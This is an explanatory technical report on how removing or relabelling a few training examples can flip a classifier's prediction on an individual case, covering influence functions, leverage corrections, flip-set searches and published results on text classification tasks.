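# How small changes in training data flip a model's predictions on individual cases

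## What does it mean for a change in training data to flip a prediction?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". A learning algorithm derives the classifier's rules from a training set, a collection of earlier inputs with the right answers. Changing the training set produces a different classifier, which may be just as accurate overall but disagree with the old one about a particular input. A prediction *flips* when the predicted category of one input changes after someone alters the training data and retrains the classifier.

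Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, describe a film-review classifier that wrongly predicted "negative" for a sentence praising a film for rising above its plot of sex, drugs and show tunes. Their search method traced the error to one training example, a negative review that called its film a melange of sex, psychology, drugs and philosophy. Without that review in the training set, the classifier would have predicted "positive". The two texts share little beyond a few words, so anyone with a stake in the result would have a decent argument for overturning it.

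### From training data to a prediction

Each *example* in the training set consists of an input (the text of a review) and a *label* (the class that counts as correct for it). The learning algorithm uses the whole set to produce a trained model. The *test case* is the single input whose prediction we are examining, and it is not in the training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, write *f*<sub>A</sub>(*x*; *S*) for the result of training on a set *S* with algorithm *A* and then evaluating the model on the input *x*. Here, *x* and *A* stay fixed, and only *S* varies.

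Most classifiers compute a number, or *score*, before they output a class. With two classes, the score is usually an estimated probability, and the prediction is "positive" when the score is above a *decision threshold*. The threshold is often 0.5, but Yang and colleagues set it at 0.25 for a hate-speech dataset with very unequal classes.

The *margin* is the distance between the score and the threshold at which the predicted class changes. At a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same prediction, with margins of 0.01 and 0.49. For more than two classes, Ilyas and colleagues define the margin as the raw score of the correct class minus the highest raw score among the wrong classes. This margin is negative whenever the model gets the case wrong, so a flip from one wrong class to another may not show up in it.

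Retraining on altered data usually shifts the score a little, and the predicted class changes only if the shift exceeds the margin. A wide margin makes a flip less likely but doesn't rule it out, because particular training examples affect some test cases much more strongly than others.

### Changes to the data, and ways to measure their effect

Researchers study several kinds of change to training data. *Removing* examples means deleting them before training. *Relabelling* an example keeps its input and changes its label. With two classes, this is equivalent to removing the example and adding one with the same input and the opposite label, so relabelling an example usually affects predictions more than removing it. *Adding* examples is a common method of data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a model predicts.

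*Resampling* replaces the whole training set with a random draw. The usual method is the bootstrap, in which an analyst with *N* examples draws *N* times with replacement, so some examples appear more than once and others not at all. The chance that a given example is left out is (1 − 1/*N*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which approaches 1/e, or about 0.37, as *N* grows. In *Bagging Predictors*, Breiman (1996) trained many models on such draws and combined their predictions by vote. Each draw left out about 37% of the cases, a far larger change than deleting one film review.

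The simplest measurement is *leave-one-out retraining*, which means deleting one training example, retraining the model, and checking whether the prediction on the test case flips. Doing this for every example in a training set of *N* examples takes *N* retrainings.

Often no single deletion is enough to flip a prediction. The *minimal flip set* is the smallest set of training examples whose removal (or relabelling, where stated) flips it, and the *flip-set size* is the number of examples in that set. Finding the set by trial is impractical for all but tiny datasets, because a training set of 1,000 examples contains more than 166 million groups of three, and each group would need a separate retraining. Practical methods use shortcuts such as influence functions, which estimate the effect of a removal without retraining. If a shortcut finds a set of 40 examples and retraining confirms the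 flip, the true flip-set size is 40 or less. Yang and colleagues point out that several distinct sets may each flip the prediction, which complicates any claim that one of them is "the" reason for it.

To compute the *flip rate*, an analyst retrains a model many times on varied data and takes the share of pairs of retrained models that disagree about the test case. If a fraction *q* of a large collection of models predicts "positive", two models picked at random disagree with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*). Breiman discusses a case in which 60% of retrained models predict one class and 40% the other, which gives a flip rate of 0.48. With two classes and many models, the rate cannot go much above 0.5, so these models disagree almost as often as if each had chosen its class by coin toss.

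### A vote among five neighbours

All this is easy to check by hand with a nearest-neighbour classifier. It finds the five training examples most similar to a test case and takes a majority vote of their labels. If the vote is 3 to 2 for "positive", the score is 3/5, or 0.6, and the margin at a threshold of 0.5 is 0.1.

| Change to the training set | Vote afterwards (positive to negative) | Flip? |
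|---|---|---|
| Relabel one of the three positive neighbours | 2 to 3 | Yes |
| Remove one positive neighbour; the sixth-nearest example is negative | 2 to 3 | Yes |
| Remove one positive neighbour; the sixth-nearest example is positive | 3 to 2 | No |
| Remove one negative neighbour | 3 to 2 or 4 to 1 | No |
| Add a negative example very close to the test case; the old fifth neighbour was positive | 2 to 3 | Yes |
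| Add a negative example very close to the test case; the old fifth neighbour was negative | 3 to 2 | No |
| Remove or relabel any example outside the nearest five | 3 to 2 | No |

Relabelling one positive neighbour always flips the prediction here, because that neighbour stays in the nearest five and now votes negative. Removing it instead brings the sixth-nearest neighbour into the vote. If the sixth is also positive, the vote stays 3 to 2, and one has to keep deleting positive examples until a third negative one enters the nearest five. The number of deletions equals the number of positive examples closer than the third-nearest negative one, minus two. If there are 3 such positives, the flip-set size is 1. If there are 50, it is 48, although relabelling a single neighbour would still flip the prediction. The margin is 0.1 in both cases, so the score alone does not distinguish them.

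### The worst change and the typical change

A prediction can flip when one particular training example is deleted and still rarely change when examples are deleted at random. Suppose the five-neighbour classifier has 1,000 training examples, and the test case has three positive neighbours, two negative ones, and a negative sixth neighbour. Deleting any one of the three positive neighbours flips the prediction, but none of the other 997 single deletions does. Deleting ten examples at random flips it at most about 3% of the time, because at least one of the three positive neighbours has to be among the ten.

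The flip-set size describes the worst small change, the one a well-informed opponent would pick, while the flip rate describes a typical change, drawn at random. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from comparing one with the other. The worst change matters for a poisoning attack and for someone disputing a decision, like the student in Yang and colleagues' example whose poor essay grade might depend on a few badly chosen training essays. The typical change matters to a hospital that wants to know whether next year's patient records would have led to a different diagnosis.

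Removing a small, selected set of training images can flip a prediction that would survive the random removal of many more. Ilyas and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs with 50,000 training images. For half of the test images, they could make the models wrong by removing fewer than 200 training images, or by relabelling 35, with a different set selected for each test image. They also trained networks on random halves of the training set, and these were still about 90% accurate. Two models that are each right on 90% of the test images must both be right on at least 80% of them, so most predictions stay the same when 25,000 training images are removed at random.

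If some random removal of 200 training examples flips a prediction, then the worst removal of 200 flips it too. A proof that no change up to a stated size can flip the prediction, called a *certificate*, therefore covers every random change of the same kind and size. However, a low flip rate under random changes does not guarantee that the prediction will survive a deliberately selected change.

The word "stable" can mislead. Breiman describes nearest-neighbour classifiers as stable, but with a single neighbour and two classes, relabelling one training example can flip any prediction. His argument concerns random resampling. The nearest neighbour appears in about 63% of bootstrap draws, so a vote among many retrained models nearly always gives the original prediction. Individual retrained models are less dependable. If the nearest neighbour is positive and everything else nearby is negative,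 the 37% of models that lack this neighbour predict "negative", and the flip rate, the chance that two retrained models disagree, is about 0.47.

### Altered inputs and random seeds

A prediction can also flip because the test input changes, as when someone alters a word in the review or some pixels in the photograph. In the flips discussed here, the input stays the same and a change in the training data produces a different model. The remedies differ too, since a person affected by a decision may have no honest way to change the facts of their case but could still object to the examples used to train the model.

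*Seed variation* is harder to separate from the effect of changing the data. Training a neural network usually starts from random settings and goes through the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models, which may give different predictions for the test case. If a researcher removes one example, retrains once and sees a flip, the removal may not have caused it. Some models avoid this problem, such as the form of logistic regression that Yang and colleagues use. Its training objective has a single best solution, so if training reaches that solution, any difference between two models must come from the data.

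For neural networks, Ilyas and colleagues treat the output as random and study its average over training runs. A prediction's *data support*, which is related to the flip-set size, is then the smallest set of training examples whose removal makes retrained models misclassify the case on average. Their *datamodels* are simple functions, fitted to many training runs, that predict the output on one case from the list of training examples included. Another option is to measure both sources of disagreement, as *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) does for models of medical risk, with separate flip rates for resampled and fixed training data. The fixed-data rate is the baseline, and only disagreement beyond it can count as evidence that the change in data made the difference.

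### Early history

Statisticians met the problem first in regression, where the output is a number and there is no class to flip. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator, that is, its response to a very small disturbance of the data. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, worked out how far a fitted line moves after the deletion of one data point *i*, without having to fit it again:

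*D*<sub>i</sub> = (*t*<sub>i</sub>² / *p*) · *v*<sub>i</sub> / (1 − *v*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *p* is the number of parameters and *t*<sub>i</sub> is the point's residual (the gap between its observed and fitted values) divided by its standard error. The quantity *v*<sub>i</sub> is the point's *leverage*, which measures how strongly its position lets it affect the fit, whatever its label. A point with leverage 0.9 and an unremarkable *t* of 1 moves the fit as much as a point with leverage 0.25 that misses the line by 5.2 standard errors, so an influential example need not look like an error. In employment figures for 1947 to 1962, Cook found the largest residual in 1956 but the largest influence in 1951. He also gave a version of the measure for the change in a single predicted value, which is very nearly the subject of this report. In *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for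 detecting influential cases in regression*, Cook and Weisberg (1980) dealt with groups of cases as well as single ones, and warned that a fitted model may reflect the oddities of a few cases more than the overall pattern. Yang and colleagues trace the influence formula they build on partly to Cook and Weisberg's later book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression* (1982).

Breiman (1996), in *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection*, called a fitting procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the predictors it produces. His main example was subset selection, which builds a regression from only a few of the available variables, so changing one data case can change which variables are included. Ridge regression, which keeps all the variables and shrinks their coefficients, changes little. In the simplest setting, subset selection keeps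 a coefficient whole if it exceeds a cut-off and otherwise sets it to zero, so a small change in the data can make a coefficient near the cut-off jump to or from zero. Ridge regression divides every coefficient by the same number, so a small change in the data changes the coefficients only slightly. Breiman counted decision trees and neural networks among the unstable procedures, and ridge and nearest-neighbour regression among the stable ones. A decision threshold is also a cut-off, so even when a learning algorithm is stable in the sense that changing one example can barely move its scores, that change can still flip the prediction for a case whose score lies close enough to the threshold.

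## How can the effect of removing a training point be estimated without retraining?

An *influence function* estimates the effect of leave-one-out retraining from a single trained model. An analyst calculates how the fitted parameters would change if one example had slightly less weight in training, then extrapolates to zero weight. The derivation assumes that the training objective has a single optimum, as in regularised logistic regression.

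### From a small change in weight to a removal

Let *θ* stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The *loss* *L*(*z*<sub>i</sub>, *θ*) measures how badly the model fits training example *i*. Training finds the parameters *θ̂* that minimise

*R*(*θ*) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *L*(*z*<sub>i</sub>, *θ*) + (*λ*/2)‖*θ*‖²

The last term, called regularisation, penalises large parameters. If each loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped) and *λ* is positive, *R* has exactly one minimum.

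Now give example *i* some extra weight *ε*, so that training minimises *R*(*θ*) + *ε* *L*(*z*<sub>i</sub>, *θ*). Choosing *ε* = −1/*N* cancels the example's term, which is the same as removing it. Write *θ*(*ε*) for the new minimum. The gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter, is zero there:

∇*R*(*θ*(*ε*)) + *ε* ∇*L*(*z*<sub>i</sub>, *θ*(*ε*)) = 0

Differentiate this equation with respect to *ε* and then set *ε* to zero. The first term becomes *H* · d*θ*/d*ε*, where *H* is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of *R* at *θ̂*. It describes how sharply the objective curves in each direction. The second term becomes *g*<sub>i</sub>, the gradient of example *i*'s loss at *θ̂*. Hence

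d*θ*/d*ε* = −*H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>i</sub>

Removal means *ε* = −1/*N*, so the minus signs cancel, and the parameters move by about (1/*N*) *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>i</sub>. If *s*(*θ*) is the score on the test case, the chain rule gives

Δ*s* ≈ (1/*N*) ∇*s*(*θ̂*)<sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> *g*<sub>i</sub>

The estimate predicts a flip when Δ*s* is towards the decision threshold and larger than the margin. The positive sign makes sense because *g*<sub>i</sub> points in the direction that increases the loss on example *i*, and training no longer minimizes that loss once the example is removed.

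Published versions of the formula differ in sign and scale. Koh and Liang's *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017), which brought the method into modern machine learning, defines influence as the effect of *adding* weight, so its formula has a minus sign. Other researchers sum the Hessian over the examples instead of averaging it, so their formulas need no separate 1/*N*. Yang and colleagues define the Hessian as an average, but their equation for the effect of a removal omits the 1/*N* and has a minus sign. As printed, it gives a change that is *N* times too large and in the wrong direction. Their algorithm has the right sign, and it also has the right scale if its Hessian is a sum. An extra factor of *N* doesn't change a ranking of training examples by influence, but it makes a comparison with the margin wrong.

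Koh and Liang include the penalty in each example's loss, so removing an example also removes 1/*N* of the penalty. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, keep it separate, as in the derivation above. Anyone who checks an estimate by retraining has to treat the penalty the same way in both calculations.

### What each factor measures

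The gradient *g*<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly example *i* pulls on the trained model's parameters. In logistic regression, its size is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the label other than the recorded one. This factor is only 0.01 for an example that the model fits with 99% confidence, so removing that example usually changes the model very little. The factor is 0.9 for a mislabelled example whose recorded label gets a probability of 10%.

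Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. In directions where the objective curves sharply, a small change in the parameters would raise the loss on many other examples, so removing a point moves the parameters little. They move furthest along flat directions, as *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) also notes. The penalty adds *λ* to the curvature in every direction, so stronger regularisation makes single examples less influential.

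The test gradient ∇*s* measures how much the score on this test case depends on each parameter. In a linear model, it is the test input. If a film-review classifier has one parameter per word, changing the parameter for "melange" does not affect the score of a test review that lacks the word.

Including the Hessian can change whether a training example appears to help or harm a prediction. Koh and Liang showed this with a logistic regression that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, the estimate depended on how similar the training and test images were. Pixel values are never negative, so neither were the similarity scores, and every training 7 appeared to help the classification of a test 7. With the Hessian included, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful, because they were different enough from the test image, by the model's measure, to make "7" less likely.

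For confident predictions, estimating the change in the predicted probability, as Yang and colleagues do, can miss a flip that would be caught by estimating the change in the linear score, as Koh, Ang and colleagues do. If a logistic model gives "positive" a probability of 99%, its linear score (the logarithm of the odds) is about 4.6, so a change of −4.6 would bring the probability down to a threshold of 0.5. The first-order formula for the probability multiplies that change by 0.99 × 0.01, which gives a drop of less than 0.05 when the actual drop would be 0.49.

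### The exact answer for least squares

Linear least squares chooses the parameters that minimise the sum of squared *residuals*. The residual *e*<sub>i</sub> is the label of example *i* minus its fitted value. For this model, an exact formula gives the effect of deleting a training example, using only the original fit.

Fitted values in least squares depend linearly on the labels. Raising the label of example *i* by one unit raises the score on test case *t* by

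*h*<sub>ti</sub> = *x*<sub>t</sub><sup>T</sup> (*X*<sup>T</sup>*X*)<sup>−1</sup> *x*<sub>i</sub>

where the rows of *X* are the training inputs. It raises the example's own fitted value by *h*<sub>ii</sub>, which is the example's leverage, the quantity that Cook wrote as *v*<sub>i</sub>.

The formula follows from a thought experiment:

1. Delete example *i* and refit. Let *u* be its label minus the new model's prediction for it.
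2. Put the example back, but with its label lowered by *u*. It now lies exactly on the new fit, so the fit doesn't move.
3. Restore the true label by raising it by *u*. This brings back the original model. On the way, the fitted value of example *i* rises by *h*<sub>ii</sub>*u* and the score on the test case by *h*<sub>ti</sub>*u*.

The example's residual in the original model is therefore *e*<sub>i</sub> = *u* − *h*<sub>ii</sub>*u*, which gives *u* = *e*<sub>i</sub> / (1 − *h*<sub>ii</sub>). Removal undoes the last step, so

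Δ*s* = −*h*<sub>ti</sub> *e*<sub>i</sub> / (1 − *h*<sub>ii</sub>)

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) proves an equivalent result by matrix algebra. With squared loss and no penalty, the influence function gives −*h*<sub>ti</sub> *e*<sub>i</sub>, the same expression without the denominator. This estimate always has the right sign but underestimates the size of the effect unless the effect is zero. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, use this error to dispute the common view that influence functions are accurate for linear models, and show that it can make the method pick the wrong example as the most influential.

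The denominator matters more when leverage is high. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to the number of parameters *p*, so their average is *p*/*N*. With 10 parameters and 1,000 examples, the average is 0.01, and a typical estimate falls short by about 1%. With 500 parameters and 1,000 examples, the average is 0.5, and the exact change for an example with average leverage is double the estimate. Leverage is high for inputs far from the rest of the data and low for inputs with others nearby. If two examples have identical inputs, neither can have leverage above 0.5. If an example's leverage is exactly 1, the fit passes through it whatever its label, and the remaining data don't determine a unique fit without it.

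### A line with one distant point

Suppose a classifier fits a line through the origin by least squares and predicts the positive class when the score is above 0. Three training points lie at *x* = 1 with label +1, and one lies at *x* = 4 with label −1. The slope is the sum of *xy* divided by the sum of *x*²:

(1 + 1 + 1 − 4) / (1 + 1 + 1 + 16) = −1/19

The model therefore gives a test case at *x* = 1 a score of −0.053 and classifies it as negative, even though all three training points there are positive.

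| Point removed | Residual | Leverage | First-order change in score | Exact change | Score after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three at *x* = 1 | +1.053 | 0.053 | −0.055 | −0.058 | −0.111 |
| The point at *x* = 4 | −0.789 | 0.842 | +0.166 | +1.053 | +1.000 |

Without the distant point, the line runs exactly through the other three, and the test case scores +1. The first-order estimate of that score is +0.11. It correctly predicts a flip but underestimates the change by a factor of 19/3, or about six. For the nearby points, it underestimates the change by only 5%. The distant point is the most influential of the four but has the smallest residual. In Cook's employment figures, too, the most influential point does not have the largest residual.

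The estimate can miss a flip altogether. If the distant point is moved out to *x* = 10 with the same label, the test case scores −0.068, and removing the point still gives exactly +1. But the line now passes closer to the point, so the point's residual shrinks to −0.32, and the first-order estimate of the change is only 0.031. The predicted score after removal is −0.037, which is still negative. As the point gains more control over the fit, its residual and estimated influence both shrink.

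### Correcting the estimate

The denominator is missing because the influence function uses the Hessian of the full training set, even though removing an example also removes its contribution to the curvature of the objective. A single *Newton step* uses the Hessian of the remaining examples and moves to the minimum of the quadratic that matches the new objective's slope and curvature at the old parameters. In least squares the objective is itself quadratic, so one step gives the retrained model exactly. In logistic regression the curvature changes with the parameters, so the step is only an approximation, though usually a good one.

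The price is a new inverse Hessian for each removal, while the influence function can reuse the same one throughout. For single examples in logistic regression there is a cheap way round this, which Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, recommend: divide the ordinary estimate by 1 − *h*<sub>i</sub>, with

*h*<sub>i</sub> = *p*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>) *x*<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> *H*<sup>−1</sup> *x*<sub>i</sub>

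Here *p*<sub>i</sub> is the model's predicted probability for example *i*, and *H* is the summed Hessian. The leverage now depends on the prediction as well as the position, and it is small for examples the model classifies with confidence. The correction was tested on photographs of trucks and automobiles, with 9,600 training examples and 2,048 features for each. A test image was added to the training set with the wrong label, and both methods were used to estimate how removing it would change the model's score on that image. The ordinary estimates tended to be too small, and the rescaled ones came much closer to the results of retraining.

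Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derived the gap between the two methods' errors for logistic regression on idealised, normally distributed data. When one random example is removed, the influence function's average error in the parameters is larger than the Newton step's by a factor of roughly √*d*, where *d* is the number of parameters, so with 100 parameters it would be about ten times larger. This result ignores logarithmic factors and assumes that *N*, the number of training examples, is much larger than *d*². Both errors shrink in proportion to 1/*N*², so either method is accurate enough when there is plenty of data and few parameters.

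### Koh and Liang's method for large models

The Hessian of a model with *p* parameters has *p* × *p* entries. A logistic regression that sorts handwritten digits into ten classes has 7,840 parameters, so its Hessian has about 61 million entries. For a network with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion. With *N* training points, forming and inverting the matrix takes on the order of *Np*² + *p*³ operations.

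Koh and Liang avoid computing *H*<sup>−1</sup> explicitly by solving for the vector *v* = *H*<sup>−1</sup>∇*s*. (They used the gradient of the test loss, but the calculation is the same for a score.) The estimate for each training example is then (1/*N*) times the dot product of *v* with that example's gradient. Solving for *v* takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once per test case because *v* does not depend on the training example.

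To find *v*, they need only the product of the Hessian with a given vector. This product is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move along the vector, and software can compute it for one example in about the time it takes to compute a gradient. They used two ways of getting from such products to the inverse:

- *Conjugate gradients* turns the equation *Hv* = ∇*s* into a minimisation problem and improves a trial solution step by step. Each step goes through all *N* examples. An exact answer can take *p* steps, but far fewer usually give a good one.
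- *Stochastic estimation* starts from the guess *v* = ∇*s* and repeatedly replaces *v* with ∇*s* + *v* − *H*<sub>j</sub>*v*, where *H*<sub>j</sub> is the Hessian of the loss on one randomly drawn training example. If there were a single parameter with curvature 0.5 and a test gradient of 1, and every draw had that same curvature, the guesses would run 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on towards 2, which is 1/0.5. With real, varying draws the guesses are noisy, so Koh and Liang averaged several runs. They also scaled the loss down where necessary, since the guesses diverge if the curvature is too large.

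Very large models need cruder approximations. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to approximate the Hessian in language models. The simplest treats the curvature as equal in all directions, which amounts to leaving the Hessian out, as in the experiment with the 1s and 7s.

### Checks against retraining

Koh and Liang's main test used the ten-class digit model, trained on 55,000 images. They picked a test image that the model got wrong and took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence on its loss. They then removed each of these in turn, retrained, and found that the change in loss closely matched the estimate. Stochastic estimation also worked well with ten runs of 5,000 draws each, fewer in total than the number of training images. A single run gave noisier estimates but still identified the most influential images.

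Koh and Liang also tested models that break the assumptions of the derivation. A linear support vector machine is a classifier whose loss consists of two straight pieces joined at a corner. The Hessian measures curvature, which this loss lacks, and the estimates were far too large. When Koh and Liang rounded off the corner to compute the estimates, their correlation with the actual changes rose to 0.95. For a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, whose training had not converged, they had to artificially add 0.01 to the curvature, and the correlation was 0.86. To measure the actual changes, they resumed training from the network's existing parameters so that random initialisation could not add to the differences.

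The logistic regression result is good evidence that the method works on a large dataset with a convex model, but it has some gaps as evidence that the method can predict flips. Koh and Liang measured the loss on a test image, which can change a lot without changing the predicted class. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all six times too small would still correlate perfectly with the true effects. Finally, Koh and Liang selected training images by *estimated* influence, so they could not have found one with a large effect and a small estimate, like the point at *x* = 10.

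### Relabelling, and removing several examples

The same derivation covers relabelling, which shifts a weight of 1/*N* from the old version of an example to the new one, so the old gradient minus the new one replaces *g*<sub>i</sub>. In logistic regression, the size of this difference doesn't depend on how well the model fits the example. For an example that the model fits with 99% confidence, the first-order effect of relabelling is therefore 100 times that of removal.

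High leverage can reverse the order, so that removing a point changes a prediction more than relabelling it does. In least squares, relabelling doesn't change the Hessian, so the first-order estimate of its effect is exact. Changing the label of the point at *x* = 4 from −1 to +1 raises the test score by 2 × 4/19, from −0.053 to +0.368. Removing the point raises the score to +1, because a relabelled point still keeps the fitted line close to it.

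The usual way to estimate the effect of removing a group of examples is to add up the estimates for each example. This is correct to first order, because the effects of small changes to several examples' weights add up. One estimate per training example is therefore enough to estimate the effect of removing any group. To find the group of *k* examples with the largest predicted effect in one direction, an analyst can pick the *k* examples with the largest individual estimates in that direction.

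Least squares again has an exact formula to compare with, in which the matrix *I* − *H*<sub>SS</sub> replaces 1 − *h*<sub>ii</sub>. The diagonal of *H*<sub>SS</sub> contains the leverages of the removed examples, and the other entries are the cross-terms between them. The cross-terms account for how removing one example gives another more influence on the fit. In the example with the distant point at *x* = 4, removing two of the three nearby points lowers the test score by 0.124, while the first-order estimates add up to 0.111. Correcting each estimate for its own leverage brings the sum to 0.117. The remaining difference comes from the cross-terms, which a sum of single effects cannot include.

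## How few training points are enough to flip a prediction?

In published experiments, flipping a prediction required changing anywhere from one to several hundred training examples, usually out of thousands. The number depends on the test case, the model, the quality of the search, and whether the analyst removes or relabels examples. For some test cases, the search finds no set of examples that flips the prediction.

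### Searching by estimated effect

Yang and colleagues worked on text classification with two classes and regularised logistic regression. They used influence functions to estimate how much each removal would change the predicted probability for a test case, and then built a flip set as follows:

1. Rank the training examples by estimated effect, starting with the one whose removal would push the probability furthest towards the decision threshold.
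2. Go down the ranking and add up the effects until the total exceeds the margin. The examples counted so far are the candidate set.
3. Train the model again without the candidate set and check whether the prediction flips.

The search fails if the total never exceeds the margin, however many examples it includes.

Suppose the model gives a review a 0.62 probability of being positive and the threshold is 0.50, so the margin is 0.12. If the largest estimated effects are 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 and 0.02, the first three add up to 0.11, which is less than the margin, and all four add up to 0.13, which exceeds it, so the candidate set has four examples.

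A refined version of the search can shrink this set before retraining. It estimates what the model's parameters would be without the candidate set, uses them to re-estimate the effect of each example in the set, and repeats the count among those examples only. If the two largest effects are now 0.07 and 0.06, two examples are enough. The search stops when a pass no longer shrinks the set, which took 2.3 passes on average. The refined search is slower but still fast enough in practice. For movie reviews with word counts as features, searching for all 872 test cases took 239 seconds instead of 5, which is still well under a second per case.

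Yang and colleagues also compared their ranking with simpler ones on the movie reviews. They removed between 50 and 3,000 training examples, chosen by similarity to the test case, by several other gradient-based scores, or at random. Removing the examples with the largest estimated effect on the prediction changed the predicted probabilities the most.

### Results on five text tasks

The table gives the results for five tasks and two kinds of features. Word-count features record only how often each word occurs in a text. For BERT features, a pretrained language model turns each text into a list of numbers, which logistic regression takes as input. In the last two columns, the number before the arrow is from a single pass and the number after it is from the refined search.

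| Task and features | Training examples | Test cases with a candidate set | Mean size of the set | Test cases that flipped on retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, word counts | 6,920 | 78% | 247 → 151 | 78% → 78% |
| Movie reviews, BERT | 6,920 | 79% | 484 → 303 | 76% → 72% |
| Essay grades, word counts | 11,678 | 12% | 352 → 134 | 12% → 11% |
| Essay grades, BERT | 11,678 | 9% | 484 → 135 | 9% → 8% |
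| Emotion, word counts | 9,025 | 91% | 500 → 345 | 91% → 91% |
| Emotion, BERT | 9,025 | 83% | 524 → 327 | 78% → 71% |
| Hate speech, word counts | 9,632 | 67% | 808 → 415 | 65% → 60% |
| Hate speech, BERT | 9,632 | 53% | 546 → 239 | 49% → 44% |
| Tweets, word counts | 18,000 | 99% | 345 → 177 | 98% → 91% |
| Tweets, BERT | 18,000 | 90% | 858 → 569 | 73% → 68% |

The mean size of the refined set is between 1% and about 4.5% of the training examples, but for many test cases the search needed only tens of examples, and for some only one. The film review about sex, drugs and show tunes is one such case. Another is a student's essay about a brave cyclist, which deserved an A but got a lower grade from the model. The model would have given it an A if it had been trained without one particular essay, about the mood of a memoir.

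Yang and colleagues write that retraining without the candidate set almost always flips the prediction. This holds for movie reviews with word counts, where every candidate set worked, to the nearest percent, but not for tweets with BERT features. For those tweets, the refined search produced a set for 90% of test cases but the prediction flipped for only 68%, so about a quarter of the sets failed. Refinement made the sets smaller on every task but never made them more reliable. Someone who needs a confirmed flip could try the smaller set first, then the larger one if that fails.

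The mean sizes leave out test cases where the search found nothing. This matters most for the essays, where the mean of 134 covers only the easiest 12% of cases. That row is therefore not evidence that essay grades are as fragile as movie-review predictions.

The other 88% of essay grades can probably flip too, since a flip set exists for almost any prediction, though it may contain thousands of examples. For instance, only about 10% of the training essays have an A. If an analyst removed all the others, the model would train only on A essays and would presumably give every essay an A. A failed search means that the estimated effects never add up to the margin.

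### Confident predictions with small flip sets

Yang and colleagues found that confident predictions generally have larger flip sets, but there were many exceptions. Removing a small number of training examples would have changed some predictions that the model made with moderate or high confidence.

As in the vote among five neighbours, two predictions with the same score can have flip sets of different sizes. If a review contains a telling word that occurs in only three training reviews, those three may account for most of a confident score. Another review may get the same score from common words that appear in hundreds of training reviews.

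The search also strengthens the link between confidence and set size, because its estimated changes in probability come out too small for confident predictions. For a prediction of probability *p*, the search keeps adding examples until their estimated effect on the linear score reaches

(*p* − 0.5) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

although the change needed to reach a threshold of 0.5 is only ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). At 90% confidence, the search demands a change of 4.4 when 2.2 would do. At 99%, it demands about 49 when 4.6 would do. Each further example in the ranking has a smaller effect than the last, so doubling the total takes at least twice as many examples. Other errors in the estimates may partly offset this, but the search probably exaggerates the flip sets of very confident predictions. The small sets that it does find for confident predictions are all the more striking.

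### Relabelling instead of removing

*Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) has the same first author as that study, Jinghan Yang, and uses nearly the same search to choose which training examples to relabel. The search estimates how the predicted probability would change if each example had the opposite label, ranks the examples by that estimate, and goes down the ranking in a single pass. The paper keeps four of the text tasks and adds a table of consumer loans, where the model predicts who will default.

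Relabelling took far fewer examples than removal. The table compares the mean set sizes on three tasks and gives the share of test cases that flipped after relabelling and retraining. Where there are two percentages, one is for word counts and the other for BERT features.

| Task | Training examples | Mean set for removal (refined search) | Mean set for relabelling | Test cases that flipped after relabelling |
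|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 21,120 | 440 | 67 | 49% |
| Movie reviews | 6,920 | 637 | 139 | 72% and 73% |
| Hate speech | 9,632 | 412 | 49 | 87% and 86% |

The removal sets here are larger than in the earlier study (637 examples against 151 or 303 for the movie reviews), so sizes are best compared within one study. On these three tasks, flipping a prediction by removing examples took about five to eight times as many examples as relabelling them.

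Relabelling training examples is stronger than removing them partly because it also pushes the model in the opposite direction, which matters most for examples that the model already fits well. Another reason is that training examples can be redundant. If fifty similar examples support a prediction, removing ten leaves forty that still support it, whereas relabelling ten leaves the same forty but adds ten that oppose it. Ilyas and colleagues describe the difference in terms of necessity: if removing a small set of examples flips a prediction, those examples were necessary for it, whereas relabelling can flip a prediction that has plenty of support.

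In the abstract of their paper, Yang, Xu and Yu claim that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training points "can always flip a prediction", but in the body they write "usually". Even "usually" overstates the results for some of the tasks. The share of test cases that flipped on retraining ranged from 39% for essays with BERT features to 87% for hate speech with word counts. These figures include sets of every size, so the share for sets below 2% cannot be higher. For the movie reviews, the sets averaged 138.5 examples, slightly over 2% of the training set, so some were above that limit. A better search might find a small set for every test case, so the results do not refute "always", but they are far from showing it.

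On the essays, with word counts, the relabelling search found a candidate set for 77% of test cases, and the removal search found one for 12%. Only about half of the relabelling sets flipped the prediction, while nearly all of the removal sets did. Relabelling still produced more confirmed flips, at 40% of all essays against 11%. Yang, Xu and Yu acknowledge the poor performance on essays but do not determine the cause.

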